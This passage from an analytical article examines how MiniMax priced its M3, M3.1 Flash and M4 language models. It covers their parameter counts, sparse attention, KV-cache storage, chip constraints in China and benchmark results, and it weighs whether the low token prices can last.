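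M3.1 Flash has about 428 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). MiniMax published the weights four days after the launch, and on the same day ModelIndex's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash* (2026) already listed four other hosts. Three charged the same prices as MiniMax, and the fourth, which stores the weights in 4 bits, charged $0.10 and $0.55. These prices make it less likely that MiniMax was selling the model far below the cost of running it.

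### How larger models stayed cheap

M3 and M3.1 Flash probably cost more to run than M2.5 on short texts, because they use more than twice as many parameters per token. On long texts they may not. With 100,000 tokens of context, M2.5 needs about 172 billion operations per token, most of them in attention. A model with 23 billion active parameters needs 46 billion operations per token for its parameters, plus whatever its attention requires.

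M3's sparse attention keeps that second part small. MiniMax says that at a million tokens, M3 needs a twentieth of the computation per token that its previous generation would. M2.5 can't accept a text that long, and the saving is smaller for shorter ones. Still, above about 17,000 tokens of context, M2.5 does more arithmetic per token than M3 does with its parameters. A model with more active parameters can therefore be cheaper to run for agents, which often work with much longer texts.

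M3 also seems to be the better model. MiniMax reported scores of 55.4% for M2.5, 56.2% for M2.7 and 59.0% for M3 on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. These gains are small, and many of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, but MiniMax says M3.1 Flash improved considerably on M3. So eight months after the launch of M2.5, customers could probably get a better model for half the price.

M3.1 Flash costs exactly as much per token as GPT-4o mini did in July 2024, when Altman used the slogan. M3.1 Flash is much more capable, since it can work for long periods as an agent and read a million tokens at once. Over those two years, customers benefited more from more capable models than from lower prices per token. Agents also use many more tokens than the chatbots of 2024 did.

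### M4 and the shortage of computing power

M4 stores 2.74 trillion parameters, 12 times as many as M2.5, and uses 66 billion for each token. The price rose by a much smaller factor, to $0.80 for input and $3.10 for output. Cached input costs $0.05, less than for M2.7.

Cached input is probably cheap because MiniMax changed how it stores the KV cache. MiniMax says that M4's cache takes up a quarter as much space per token as the previous version's, and that most of it moves from the chips' fast memory to ordinary solid-state drives. While one layer is computing, the software predicts which blocks of the cache the next layer will need and loads them in advance.

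MiniMax made these changes because it didn't have enough fast memory. Its announcement of M4, subtitled "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints", says this memory is relatively scarce in China. MiniMax designed M4 to run on several kinds of chip, including Huawei's 950DT. It reports that at 100 tokens per second, M4 on the 950DT has three times the throughput of the rival model Kimi K3.1 on NVIDIA's GB300, although the 950DT has only 13% of the GB300's computing power. MiniMax took the figures for Kimi from SemiAnalysis. Because the comparison involves two different models, it is better evidence about M4's design than about the chips.

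M4 is much more capable than M3. It scored 47 on the current version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 19 for M3, according to IT Home's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). M3 had scored 44 in June, but on an easier version. M4 matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score at less than half the cost, $1.74 per task compared with $3.68.

But $1.74 is a lot for a model whose tokens cost so little. Artificial Analysis counted 143 million output tokens for the whole set of tests, twice the median for comparable models, and 13.9 billion input tokens, or 97 for every output token. A task took 16.9 minutes on average, even though M4 generated 146 tokens per second.

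M4 is also not yet an open-weight model, so no other host can offer it for less. MiniMax plans to publish the weights after safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

You can read these developments as support for MiniMax's slogan. MiniMax kept M2.5's price for M2.7, returned to it with M3 and halved it with M3.1 Flash, while the models got better, so the price wasn't just a short-lived offer to attract customers. M4 costs more because it does harder work, and customers who don't need it can use the cheaper model. If this continues, a model as good as M4 may cost as little as M3.1 Flash in a year or so. The chip shortage could even help by forcing MiniMax to find ways to use less computing power.

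A less favourable reading is that M2.5 was cheap because it was small. To get closer to the best Western models, MiniMax gave up the design with 10 billion active parameters and raised its price. Output from Claude Opus 4.6 cost 21 times as much as output from M2.5, but output from Opus 5.5 costs only 6.5 times as much as M4's. Competition may also have forced MiniMax to keep its older models cheap, and the company was still making large losses in the first half of 2026.

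The favourable reading is right about what a given level of ability costs, at least over these ten months. But MiniMax may still charge by the token, because it has other uses for its chips. It used a fifth as much computing power for M4's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, as for its initial training. It intends to raise that to half, according to Huxiu's *MiniMax M4发布：开源模型智能与视觉Coding能力提升，3T级模型价格下探* (2026). As long as more computing power makes its models better, MiniMax has good reason to charge for every token, because generating tokens uses chips that could be used for training.
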